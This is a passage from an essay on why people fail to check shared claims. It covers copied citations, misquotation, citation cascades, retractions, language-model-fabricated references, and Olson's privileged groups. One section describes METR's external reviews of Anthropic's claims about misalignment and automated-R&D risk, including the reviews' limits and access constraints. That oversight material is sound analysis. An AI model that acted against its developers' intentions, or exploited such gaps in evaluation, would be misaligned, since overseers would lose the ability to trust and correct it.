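In the same model, the share of wrong references eventually settles at *M*/(*R* + *M* − *RM*). If everyone consulted the original, 1% of references would be wrong. With *R* at 22%, 4.6% are wrong, which matches the 196 in 4,300. If *R* fell to 5%, the share would rise to about 17%. In this model, less checking therefore leads to more errors even though people make new ones at the same rate.

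Hundreds of authors must have consulted a reliable source for the 1973 paper. In the volunteer's dilemma with perfect sharing, a couple of checkers would usually have been enough. But authors who saw the right page number just printed it, and nobody told those who had printed the wrong one or warned those about to copy it.

### Does a copied reference mean an unread paper?

An author could read the 1973 paper and still copy the reference from someone else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so anyone with the original in hand had little reason to copy. They added that someone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the misprint. In 2011 they conceded that they couldn't rigorously prove their case and defended it as the simplest explanation.

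The reply doesn't cover everyone. Someone may have read the paper years earlier and have only another paper's reference list at hand when writing. But Simkin and Roychowdhury also count as a reader anyone who took the reference from a trusted source, including a heavily used database, even though that person may never have opened the paper. Their estimate is best read as the share of authors who went to a reliable source for the reference. The share who checked that the paper supports what they cite it for could be higher or lower.

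Critics also argued that authors might repeat a misprint by chance because some misprints are more likely than others. Most of the misprints do follow a few patterns, such as a dropped digit or two swapped digits, but these patterns allow more than 50 likely misprints for a typical reference. If each error had a 1 in 50 chance of being a particular misprint, that misprint would appear about four times among 196 errors. To appear 78 times, it would need a chance of about 40%.

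Two other objections change the numbers somewhat. Some authors repeated their own earlier misprints, and allowing for this raises the 23% to 29%. The citation database also introduced errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 of the misprinted references in the original articles and found that 16 were correct there.

Across twelve famous physics papers, the estimated share of citers who had read the paper ranged from 11% to 58%. Simkin and Roychowdhury combined these results in simulations and got a middle estimate of 18%, with a 95% probability that the true share is below 34%. They conclude that authors copy about 70–90% of citations. That range applies to famous papers, the only ones with enough misprints to count. People are more likely to come across a little-known paper directly, and the model implies that about four in ten citers of a paper with only ten citations have read it.

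Copied wording gives some independent evidence of unchecked reuse. In a study by Hoerman and Nowicke that Simkin and Roychowdhury describe, two sociologists had introduced three distortions when quoting a passage from a book by Ortega. Seven later papers cited the sociologists and quoted the passage, and six repeated all three distortions. Another study found less copying. Of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and a work whose title the book got wrong, only 34 repeated the error. Simkin and Roychowdhury suggest that many of the others copied both references from a third source.

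Copying may also explain why some papers become so popular. Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled authors who each pick five papers at random, cite them, and copy each of their references with a 14% chance. In this model, about 1 paper in 420 would receive more than 500 citations, or 44 of the 18,500 they studied, which matches the actual number. They chose the five and the 14% to fit these data, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, a paper could collect 500 citations without 500 people having judged it good, just as 50 acceptances in an information cascade can rest on two clues.

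### How often papers misstate what they cite

A wrong page number in a citation does little harm, but it matters more if the cited paper doesn't support the claim. Researchers who study medical journals call this a *quotation error*, even when the author paraphrases, and usually divide these errors into major and minor ones. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) describes a major error in which an article cited a study to show that its own patients' lead levels were too low to be linked with kidney failure. The study was about rats, and their kidney failure had persisted after their lead levels returned to normal. In a minor error, an article referred to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

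Three reviews have combined the results of studies that compared claims with their sources.

| Review | Studies combined | All errors | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge (2015) | 28 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Mogull (2017) | 15 | 14.5% | about 9% | about 5% |
| Baethge and Jergas (2025) | 46 | 16.9% | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Reported error rates fell between Baethge and Jergas's first review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, and their update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, because the method changed, not because authors became more careful. Many of the original studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, although articles often cite the same reference more than once. The update divides by the number of times articles cite a source, estimating it where necessary. When they applied this method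 to the 28 studies from their first review, the error rate was 17.0%. They found no trend in the error rate for quotations published from 1984 to 2022.

The rate varies widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas would expect a new one to find anything from 5% to 46%. At the average rate, a reader who relies on a cited claim in a medical article without opening the source will be relying on a major error about one time in twelve, even though the author, any co-authors, the reviewers and the editor have all had a chance to check it.

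These rates don't tell us how many of the errors came from copying, since an author can also misread a source. Hosseini, Eve and colleagues (2020), in *MyCites*, separate the first appearance of a wrong citation from its later circulation, and describe cases in which most of a paper's citers made the same mistake. Andreas Stang had published a critique of a scale for judging the quality of medical studies. When he and his colleagues checked 100 random articles that cited it, 94 cited it as support for using the scale. Some authors may have misread the critique independently, but 94 people are unlikely to have read an article and come away with the opposite of its argument. (Authors who investigate how others cite them have often noticed a problem already, so such cases aren't typical.)

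Several papers can also misquote a source in the same way. *Stepwise surgical management of rectal foreign bodies*, a review of surgical reports, found that four later papers had misquoted the field's most cited analysis. The analysis had found no significant link between an object's size and whether surgeons could remove it without opening the abdomen, but all four reported one. One of them also misreported a measurement of the object as its distance from the body's opening. Three other papers quoted the analysis correctly, but the wrong version still circulated.

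Authors have little to lose from such mistakes. Brewin (2023), in *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique*, reports that only about 5% of articles in leading psychology and psychiatry journals attract any published critique. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the editors of *Experimental Economics* once announced that they generally wouldn't print corrections of inaccurate citations. In terms of the running example, the error rate *e* is considerable, but the loss *L* to the person who could check is close to zero.

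### How a claim gains authority without new evidence

People with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, gradually lose strength. Many researchers believed that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in their muscle fibres and damages them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) collected every English-language paper in PubMed that addressed this belief, and found 242 papers with 675 citations between them.

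| | Supporting the claim | Against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with their own data on the claim | 4 | 6 |
| Citations those papers received | about 201 | about 13 |
| All citations made in support or criticism | 636 | 21 |
| Chains of citations from paper to paper | 220,553 | 28 |

All four supporting papers came from the same laboratory, which also produced two of the opposing papers. Three other opposing papers came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

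The claim spread mostly through review articles. One review, which reported no data of its own, lay on 63% of all the citation chains, and four reviews by the same research group lay on 95%. Some citations also misreported their sources' findings. One study had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three papers cited it as confirming the claim. Those three citations led to 7,848 further chains. Other papers came to state as fact the hypothesis that the protein builds up before other damage appears, although nobody had published new evidence for it.

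A careful reader could have checked many of these citations and found nothing wrong, because the four supporting papers did support the claim. The problem was that the reference list omitted the six opposing papers. Finding them required a new literature search, which takes far longer than looking up a reference.

Greenberg suggests that the belief may be an information cascade. In theory, one piece of public evidence can break a cascade, but here the belief grew for years after six papers had published contrary evidence. Later authors missed these papers because they learned about the field from reviews that left them out. The distortions also appeared in grant proposals that won funding. Greenberg obtained nine that discussed the claim, and eight of them cited the evidence selectively or presented unsupported statements as fact.

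To test whether selective citation was enough to produce this result, Greenberg rebuilt the network by computer so that papers making the claim also cited equivalent evidence against it. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities, meaning they ranked among the most influential papers in the network. He ran no experiments on whether the claim is true. He classified the citations himself, and a colleague verified 17% of the papers, including all those with data. Other readers might classify some citations differently.

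Even a claim with no evidence can spread this way. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced a popular estimate of the share of the Earth that lichens cover to a 1987 publication that wasn't peer reviewed and gave no evidence for the figure. They found 76 academic articles that repeated the estimate, and other works had cited those articles 4,125 times.

### A correction that nobody had checked

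Many people have heard that spinach owes its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point. In the usual version, scientists in the 1890s overstated the iron content tenfold, and German chemists found the mistake in the 1930s, too late to change the public's mind. Teachers and scientists like to tell the story as a warning about careless work.

*Academic Urban Legends* (2014), by the Norwegian researcher Ole Bjørn Rekdal, examines the spinach story. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, the citations trace back to no decimal error in the 1890s and no correction in the 1930s. The names of the German chemists also change from one version to the next. Spinach is in fact an unremarkable source of iron, so the story's conclusion is true although its history is invented.

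Mielewczik and Moll (2016) show in *Spinach in Blunderland* how hard it was to get the story straight. The story's best-known source was a 1981 *British Medical Journal* editorial about scientific fraud, in which the cancer researcher Terence Hamblin gave no reference for it. Nearly 30 years later, the criminologist Mike Sutton looked for an earlier source, found none and concluded that Hamblin might have made the story up. Hamblin couldn't remember where he had got it. Sutton then found versions from the 1970s and acknowledged that Hamblin hadn't invented it.

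Spinach's reputation for being rich in iron is much older than the decimal story implies. Mielewczik and Moll found an 1846 table listing spinach's iron content and an 1852 encyclopaedia entry that called spinach rich in iron. Science Norway's *Junk science and urban legends in academic journals*, an article about Rekdal's work, traces the belief to a 1930s reference to an 1890s analysis, an account that seems to be left over from the decimal story.

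People may be especially unlikely to check a story about somebody else's failure to check, because it sounds as though it came from someone who did check. Rekdal found another example in a warning by Katherine Frost Bruner, a former editorial assistant at the American Psychological Association. She wrote that inaccurate references are a monument to their writer's carelessness, and most people who quoted the warning misquoted it.

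Authors can turn a correction into support for the mistake. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, looked at 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing a scientific myth. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral and only 40 opposed it. An author who sees the debunking paper cited next to the myth in someone else's article could easily assume that it supports the myth. Letrud and Hernes warn that criticising a widespread myth may help spread it.

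### When everyone could know that a paper is unreliable

A journal that finds a serious problem in a published paper can *retract* it, declaring that nobody should rely on it. A retraction is the closest thing scholarship has to a finished check with a public result, and an author who might cite the paper only has to see the notice to learn that result.

Many researchers who cite a retracted paper don't see the retraction, or don't act on it. According to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026), Hsiao and Schneider found in 2021 that only 5.4% of passages citing a biomedical paper after its retraction mention the retraction. Some of the other authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared. But other researchers analysed later citations of one fraudulent clinical trial and found that 96% did not mention its retraction either.

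The evidence is less clear on how much a retraction reduces citation. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* counted 6,327 citations after retraction in one field of medicine. Of 792 retracted articles with at least one citation, 621 were cited after retraction, and 238 received more citations after it than before. The review takes this as a sign that retraction doesn't reduce citation, but it relies partly on running totals, which can't fall, and the time before a retraction may be much shorter than the time after it. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider describe a fairer comparison, which used equal periods before and after retraction for 250 articles. Citations fell for 240 of them.

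Many authors therefore seem to learn of a retraction and stop citing the paper, but most of those who keep citing it write as if it had not been retracted. Brewin notes that retractions can be hard to discover, although this may improve as reference software begins to flag retracted papers.

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models invent scholarly papers as well as court cases, and they attach wrong details to real papers. A search for the title usually exposes an invented paper in about a minute, much less time than it takes to read the source.

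Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one reference that matched no existing work. Most were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. The researchers who wrote these papers study language models, so they are more likely than most people to know that the models invent references.

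Computing education shows the same increase from a low base. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) searched the field's literature and, after checking 464 suspicious references by hand, confirmed 30 fabricated ones in 14 papers. All were in the most recent papers. The number at the SIGCSE TS conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The study counted only the cases it could prove, so the true number is probably higher, but it still describes such references as relatively rare.

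Fabricated citations get past reviewers at the most selective conferences too. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 of them from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. According to the summary in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), they came from 53 papers, 66% were complete inventions, and every one had several details wrong. Ansari points out that they look legitimate because they have plausible titles, familiar authors, or working identifiers that lead to a different paper. Someone who reads the reference list without looking up the entries has no reason to question them.

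Even light checking should catch most papers with several invented references. Suppose a paper has three authors and three reviewers, and each looks up one reference in ten, chosen at random. All six would miss a single invented reference 53% of the time. If the paper contained seven, they would miss all of them about 1% of the time. *Testing Our Foundations* found seven in one paper from a 2025 conference. It is more likely that hardly anyone looked up any of the references than that there were many such submissions and reviewers caught the rest. Hosseini and colleagues think it may be unreasonable to expect unpaid reviewers to check every citation. Each co-author can assume that whoever added a reference has seen the cited paper.

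Preprints, which authors post online before peer review, go through even less scrutiny. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of non-existent citations in manuscripts submitted to the preprint server arXiv get past its moderators. The moderators don't audit reference lists, but they reject a disproportionate share of manuscripts with invented references, apparently because those manuscripts have other faults. The study also found that the real references in such papers favoured more prominent and productive authors than the references in similar papers did, which suggests that the writers had let a model choose many of the real references too.

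Ansari argues that later authors will copy invented references, but didn't measure whether they do. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that, after publication, invented references spread into the bibliographic sources that researchers and AI systems treat as factual. It warns that this could make them harder to detect, since a search for the title would then find a record. A database entry makes an invented reference easier to copy, but doesn't show that a later author has cited it.

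Simkin and Roychowdhury could treat identical misprints as copies because two people were very unlikely to make the same one independently. Repeated citations of an invented paper don't establish copying in the same way, because two people who ask the same language model about the same subject may well get the same one. If 78 articles cited it, they might have copied each other or each asked the model. To tell which, researchers would need other evidence, such as whether the later articles also cite the earlier ones.

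### When there is no reference list to follow

The same difficulty applies to AI answers in general, and it is worse there because most of them leave no public record. If one of the 50 analysts writes in a report that the supplier has no overdue debts, readers may not be able to tell that the claim came from an AI system. A second analyst who reads the report and gets the same answer from the same system may take this as confirmation. An investigator can trace citations and eventually discover that 242 papers rest on a handful of experiments, or that a famous correction has no source, but the claim about the supplier may have left no record to trace.

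Some AI answers include links, and opening them would expose some of the errors found in the scholarly record, such as an invented paper or a major misquotation. It would not expose the selective citation that Greenberg found, where every listed source supports the claim and contrary sources are left out.

A wrong AI answer is easier to correct than a wrong citation in one respect. A developer who learns of an error and corrects the system changes the answer for everyone who asks afterwards, whereas nobody can correct a page number in 78 articles that are already printed.

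## Who checks anyway, and why?

The 50 analysts all stand to lose the same amount from a wrong claim, but the users of a real claim rarely do. One of them may have so much at stake that they would gain from checking it even without help. Mancur Olson allowed for this in 1965, in the same argument that led him to doubt whether large groups would provide collective goods. He called a group *privileged* if at least one member would gain more from the good than its full cost. That member has a reason to provide it alone, and everyone else can use it.

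### One member with a large stake

Suppose the supplier has hidden its overdue debts so well that finding them means paying accountants 5,000 to go through its books. None of the analysts will do that, because each expects to lose only 10 from an unchecked claim. But a bank that has read the same AI answer is about to lend the supplier 1,000,000, and it will lose all of it if the claim is wrong. The chance of that is 10%, so the bank's expected loss is 100,000. It hires the accountants and comes out 95,000 ahead on average. If it publishes what they find, each analyst also avoids an expected loss of 10 and pays nothing.

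Adding more analysts wouldn't make up for losing the bank. A thousand analysts would together gain 10,000 from the check, twice its cost, but no single analyst would gain more than 10, so none would pay for it. Whether a group is privileged therefore depends on its largest stake, not on its size.

Olson claimed only a presumption that a privileged group will get its good, and the analysts' original check shows why he was careful. When it costs 2, any of the 50 analysts would gain by making it alone, yet in the mixed equilibrium about one claim in five goes unchecked because each analyst hopes that another will check it. A single large stake removes most of this uncertainty. If the bank joins the analysts at the same cost, it gains by skipping the check only if the chance that no analyst makes one is below 1 in 50,000. So the bank checks, and the analysts, expecting this, don't. In another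 equilibrium, one analyst always checks and the bank relies on the result, but the bank would have to be almost certain that the analyst will check.

The dilemma returns in a milder form when several parties have large stakes. If two banks are each about to lend 1,000,000 and the check costs 5,000, each bank checks 95% of the time, and about 0.25% of claims go unchecked. With ten such banks, each checks only 28% of the time, and 3.6% of claims go unchecked.

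### Why the largest stakeholder stops too early

Olson treated whether a group gets any of the good and how much it gets as separate questions. Suppose the accountants work in rounds that the bank orders in advance. Each round costs 5,000 and has a 50% chance of exposing hidden debts that earlier rounds missed. This time 10,000 analysts also rely on the claim, each with 100 at stake, so together they have 1,000,000 at stake, the same as the bank.

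| Round | Residual error afterwards | Worth to the bank | Worth to the bank and analysts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 12,500 | 25,000 |
| 4 | 0.63% | 6,250 | 12,500 |
| 5 | 0.31% | 3,125 | 6,250 |

The bank pays for four rounds. A fifth would benefit the bank and the analysts together by more than the 5,000 it costs, but it would not benefit the bank by that much, and no analyst will pay for it. The bank therefore bears the whole cost of 20,000 and gets half of the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, although he regretted the word's moral overtones.

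The analysts still benefit greatly from the bank's presence. If the same 2,000,000 were spread over 20,000 analysts with 100 each, the first round would be worth 5 to each, nobody would order it, and the residual error would stay at 10%. Splitting the bank's loan also raises the error, but by less. If a second bank takes over half of the loan, each bank has 500,000 at stake, neither will pay for a round beyond the third, and the residual error doubles to 1.25%.

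### Does it matter who has the money?

Moving stakes from one user to another changes how much checking gets done, but moving money may not. According to Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, a small redistribution of wealth among the people who contribute to a public good does not change the total amount provided.

Suppose two banks pay into a joint fund for checking claims, one giving 12,000 and the other 8,000. A tax then moves 3,000 from the first bank to the second. If the first cuts its contribution to 9,000 and the second raises its own to 11,000, the fund still holds 20,000 and each bank has as much left for other purposes as before. Both were content with that outcome before the tax, so neither has a reason to change it.

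The same reasoning applies if the government takes 3,000 from the two banks and spends it on its own checks, because the banks can cut their contributions by 3,000. The result is different if the money comes from people who were contributing nothing. If 10,000 analysts each paid a tax of 1 into the fund, they would have no contributions to cut, and the banks would cut theirs by less than 10,000 because they would spend part of their gain on more thorough checks.

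So a grant to someone who already checks may add little checking if it comes from others who also check. The result requires contributions that add up smoothly, which is roughly true of rounds of accounting but not of a single lookup. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that it also fails if contributors consider how their giving changes the prices of other goods, as very large contributors such as countries might.

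### Shareholders who watch the managers

Economists have studied unequal stakes most closely in companies. A shareholder who investigates the managers pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with every other owner. Shleifer and Vishny (1986), in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control*, point out that in a company with many small owners, investigating may not be worthwhile for any of them, and they model how a large minority shareholder partly solves the problem.

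Suppose that finding and correcting a bad decision costs 200,000 and would add 10 million to a company's value. A shareholder with 1% would gain only 100,000 and would not act. A shareholder with 5% would gain 500,000 and would act, and the other owners would gain 9.5 million without paying anything. A large shareholder solves the problem only partly, because the same 5% owner would ignore a mistake worth 3 million, since their share of the gain would be 150,000.

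*Blockholders* (Edmans and Holderness, 2017), a survey of research on large shareholders, cites a finding that 96% of US companies have at least one shareholder with 5% or more. Another study, of the ten largest non-financial companies in each of 49 countries, also found that scattered ownership was largely a myth. These findings are evidence against Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's 1932 warning that ownership of large companies had become so scattered that nobody had an incentive to check on managers any more. Edmans and Holderness think a company whose million shareholders each owned one share would be unlikely to survive.

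It is much harder to show that large shareholders improve how companies are run. Investors choose which companies to buy into, and Edmans and Holderness know of no source of variation in large holdings that would credibly separate an investor's effect on a company from the reasons for investing in it. Studies that Zeckhauser and Pound (1990) describe found that share prices rise significantly when a new large shareholder arrives, which suggests that other owners benefit. But the biggest rises came when the newcomer seemed to be seeking control, so they may reflect takeover prospects more than patient monitoring. Records of what shareholders do can also understate their influence, because managers may behave better to avoid a confrontation.

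Unlike the bank in the example, large shareholders can vote to replace the managers or sell their shares. A large sale pushes the share price down, so other owners learn something from it even if the seller doesn't explain it. The bank can refuse the loan, but that doesn't correct the AI system or tell the analysts what the accountants found.

### Who has a large stake in what an AI system says?

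Opposing lawyers come close to Olson's privileged member. Each side in a lawsuit can gain a great deal from showing that the other has cited an invented case, and looking up the citation takes minutes. Yet the man's lawyer in the dispute over the dog Kyra didn't check. Someone with a large stake must also suspect that there might be something to find. Neither side gains from exposing a false citation that suits both, and an opponent without a lawyer may not know how to expose one.

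A company that buys an AI system for 10,000 employees bears the consequences of errors in all of their work, so it can justify tests that no single employee would pay for. It will mostly test the system on its own tasks, and it has little reason to publish the results, particularly if its competitors use the same system.

An insurer can combine many small stakes into one large enough to justify a check. If it covers the 1,000 analysts against losses from wrong claims about suppliers, it takes on an expected loss of 10,000, so a check that costs 5,000 becomes worth buying. But the insurer can protect itself more cheaply by raising the premium or excluding errors by AI systems from the policy, and then nobody makes the check.

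Sometimes the producer of a claim has the most at stake. An AI laboratory that announces a mathematical proof risks its credibility if the proof is wrong, while most readers risk very little. Laboratories therefore often put their own proofs through a *proof checker* such as Lean, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most of the work is in translating the proof into that language. Once the laboratory publishes the formal version, anyone can run the checker again with almost no effort, so readers don't have to take its word that a check took place. They still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the announcement, which a proof checker can't test.

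### An evaluator who needs the producer's permission

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviews reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its own models are low. A mistake in such a report could harm many people, but METR's staff would bear only a tiny part of that harm, so METR is not a privileged member in Olson's sense. Its reasons for checking have more to do with its mission and its reputation for accuracy.

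The checks have found faults. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions in a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

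In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The METR reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. A review like this can find gaps in an argument but would probably miss a false statement about what had happened inside the company. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

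METR had much better access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, and drew on internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

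METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Outsiders can still use METR's estimate, but a reader who doubts it can't repeat the check and has to decide how far to trust METR.

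In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it lets evaluators see some information and report their conclusions because publishing the information itself would help malicious actors or competitors. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that under its new terms Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

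These terms don't answer the objection SE Gyges raises in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), which argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and that its staff wouldn't meet the legal standards of independence for accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them.

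METR's published criticisms are good evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic gives it, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a harsh report might end its access. Anthropic controls how hard checking is for METR, and some checks would be impossible without access. Even without a threat from the company, an evaluator that hopes to return next year has a reason to be careful about tone. It is hard to tell from outside how much this has affected METR's work, if at all.

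### A government that can't show its work

Governments have the most at stake in some claims. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Few users of encryption could judge such a claim, and the laboratories are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot simply repeat the work.

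The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre gave the public a second opinion on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms, and said the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

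His remarks don't make clear whether British experts worked through the mathematics themselves or accepted the Americans' conclusion. If they worked through it, two governments have checked the claim. If not, the British confirmation shows only that a well-informed agency trusts the NSA, and it isn't separate evidence for the claim. Even so, a public official who calls a discovery valid has something to lose if it turns out not to be.

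The confirmation was useful to people who couldn't use the details. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and that ordinary people needn't worry about their bank accounts, but told organisations that the deadlines for moving to newer encryption were not optional. Governments don't always want to share this much, because intelligence agencies can exploit a weakness that others don't know about. The agency best able to check a claim may therefore gain from keeping the result secret.

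### Claims that large stakeholders leave alone

The bank in the example has a similar reason for silence. If its accountants find overdue debts, it can refuse the loan without telling anyone. If it has already lent the supplier money, it may do better to collect what it is owed before other creditors find out. The group then has a privileged member who makes the check, but the analysts still rely on a false claim.

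Large stakeholders also check only what matters to them. The bank wants to know whether the supplier can repay a loan. The analysts might also need to know whether its parts meet a safety standard, and the AI system's answer to that question could be just as unreliable. No accountants will check that answer, but the analysts may assume from the bank's interest in the supplier that someone has.

Many claims have no large stakeholder. If an AI system gives 100,000 people slightly wrong advice about cleaning an oven, the total damage may far exceed the cost of finding the error, but no one person loses enough to pay for a careful test. Insurers and corporate buyers won't help, because they don't bear the losses.

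When everyone relies on the same checker, they also share its mistakes. If the bank's accountants overlook the debts, all the analysts who trust their report are wrong too, and the analysts' agreement is no evidence that the report is right.

### Curiosity, reputation and duty

People do check claims that nobody would pay them to check. Greenberg went through 242 papers to find out what supported a belief about one muscle disease, and Charlotin collects court decisions from around the world about invented citations. *c* was large for both, and it is hard to see how *eL* could have been as large. They must have gained something that the model leaves out.

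Curiosity is the least reliable substitute, because someone else's finding can satisfy it. A person who only wants to know whether the spinach story is true can read the findings of someone who has already traced it. Curiosity adds checks mainly when people enjoy the search itself.

Reputation works differently, since the credit goes to whoever finds the error. Like a trader's profit, the credit grows with the size of the mistake, measured here by how many people believed the claim. Suppose that exposing a false claim earns 0.5 in reputation for each person it misled, and that one claim in ten is false. Checking a claim with 50 believers then brings an expected 2.5 in credit, while checking one with 200,000 believers brings 10,000, enough to justify a check that costs 5,000. But reputation favours famous claims over obscure ones and gives little credit for confirming that something is true.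 It also rewards false alarms if critics can earn credit before anyone has tested their criticism.

A sense of duty needn't depend on group size. Suppose an analyst would feel bad about passing on an unchecked claim, and would put in up to 3 units of effort to avoid the feeling. A check that takes 2 units is then worth making in a group of any size, whether or not someone else has made it. This could be why team size barely affected volunteering in the experiments by Hillenbrand and colleagues, except among workers who had heard that nobody would use their ratings. People may feel less duty to do work that nobody will use.

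Duty can't get people to do very demanding checks, though, and the lawyers in the dog case skipped an easy one despite their duty. Duty probably works best when someone else can enforce it, as courts can for lawyers who sign a filing. Someone also has to have the duty in the first place, and no profession has one to the person who asks a chatbot whether a supplier pays its bills.

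## Can more accurate AI reduce what people collectively know?

An analyst who spends an afternoon checking a supplier's accounts learns whether the supplier has overdue debts. The analyst may also spot a new way of hiding debts and describe it to others in the trade. People can use that finding years later, and AI systems can learn from what people wrote about it. If AI advice is good enough to make the afternoon's work unnecessary, the decision about the supplier is no worse, but nobody discovers the new method.

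Free-riding often limits itself. The fewer people do research, the more each of them gains from it, which is why informed traders survive in Grossman and Stiglitz's market and why copying stops spreading in Rogers' paradox. Knowledge can vanish only if learning becomes less rewarding as knowledge gets scarcer. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which learning does become less rewarding in this way.

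### What one person's effort leaves for others

In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how companies get into financial trouble, is the same for everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as the state of one supplier, concerns one person's situation and is worthless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who sees the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease can't treat the patient.

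In each period of the model, a new generation decides how much effort to put into learning of any kind, including checking an AI answer against its source. Effort gives people a private clue about their own situation and adds a little to the public stock of general knowledge. Each person's addition is too small to affect their own decision, so they work only for the private clue. The stock goes out of date as the world changes, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it.

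AI gives people advice about their own situations. The better the advice, the less their own effort adds, so they make less effort. Each of them is better off at the time, but the next generation inherits a smaller stock of shared knowledge. This makes its private clues less useful, so it makes even less effort.

### Two conditions for a collapse

Whether this spiral stops depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists measure as an *elasticity*. Cutting the reward by 10% cuts effort by 10% if the elasticity is 1, and by 34% if it is 4. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a small stock of knowledge shrinks to nothing only if the elasticity is above 4.

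An example shows why the critical elasticity is 4. If general knowledge is already scarce and falls to a hundredth of its level, the reward for effort falls to about a tenth. The effort needed to maintain the stock falls to about a ten-thousandth, because there is so little left to go out of date. With an elasticity of 3, people make a thousandth of their former effort, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 5, they make a hundred-thousandth, and the stock keeps shrinking. The figure of 4 depends on the details of the model. In a version where the public contribution grows only with the square root of effort, the critical elasticity is 8.

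The other condition is that the AI advice is accurate enough. If the elasticity is above 4 but the advice is less accurate, a community can end up with a high stock of knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. Once accuracy passes a threshold, the community ends up with none, however much it starts with.

The table shows results from the model's equations for an invented community of about 80,000 people who pool what they learn. The elasticity is 5, and the community starts with a good stock of knowledge. The first column measures how much the AI advice adds to what people already know about their own situation. The other columns give the long-run chances of judging correctly.

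| AI advice adds | General question | Own situation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 68.3% | 44.9% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 70.6% | 45.2% |
| 20% | 61.2% | 72.7% | 44.5% |
| 30% | 56.2% | 74.6% | 41.9% |
| 40% | 43.2% | 76.3% | 33.0% |
| 42% | 0% | 76.7% | 0% |

People decide best when the advice is only slightly helpful. As the advice improves further, they judge their own situations better but understand the world less, and the loss outweighs the gain. At a threshold of about 41%, the long-run chance of getting the general question right drops from 37% to zero.

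If the elasticity is below 4, there is no such drop. The stock of general knowledge still shrinks as the advice improves, and people are eventually worse off than with less accurate advice, but some general knowledge survives at any given level of accuracy.

### Limiting accuracy on purpose

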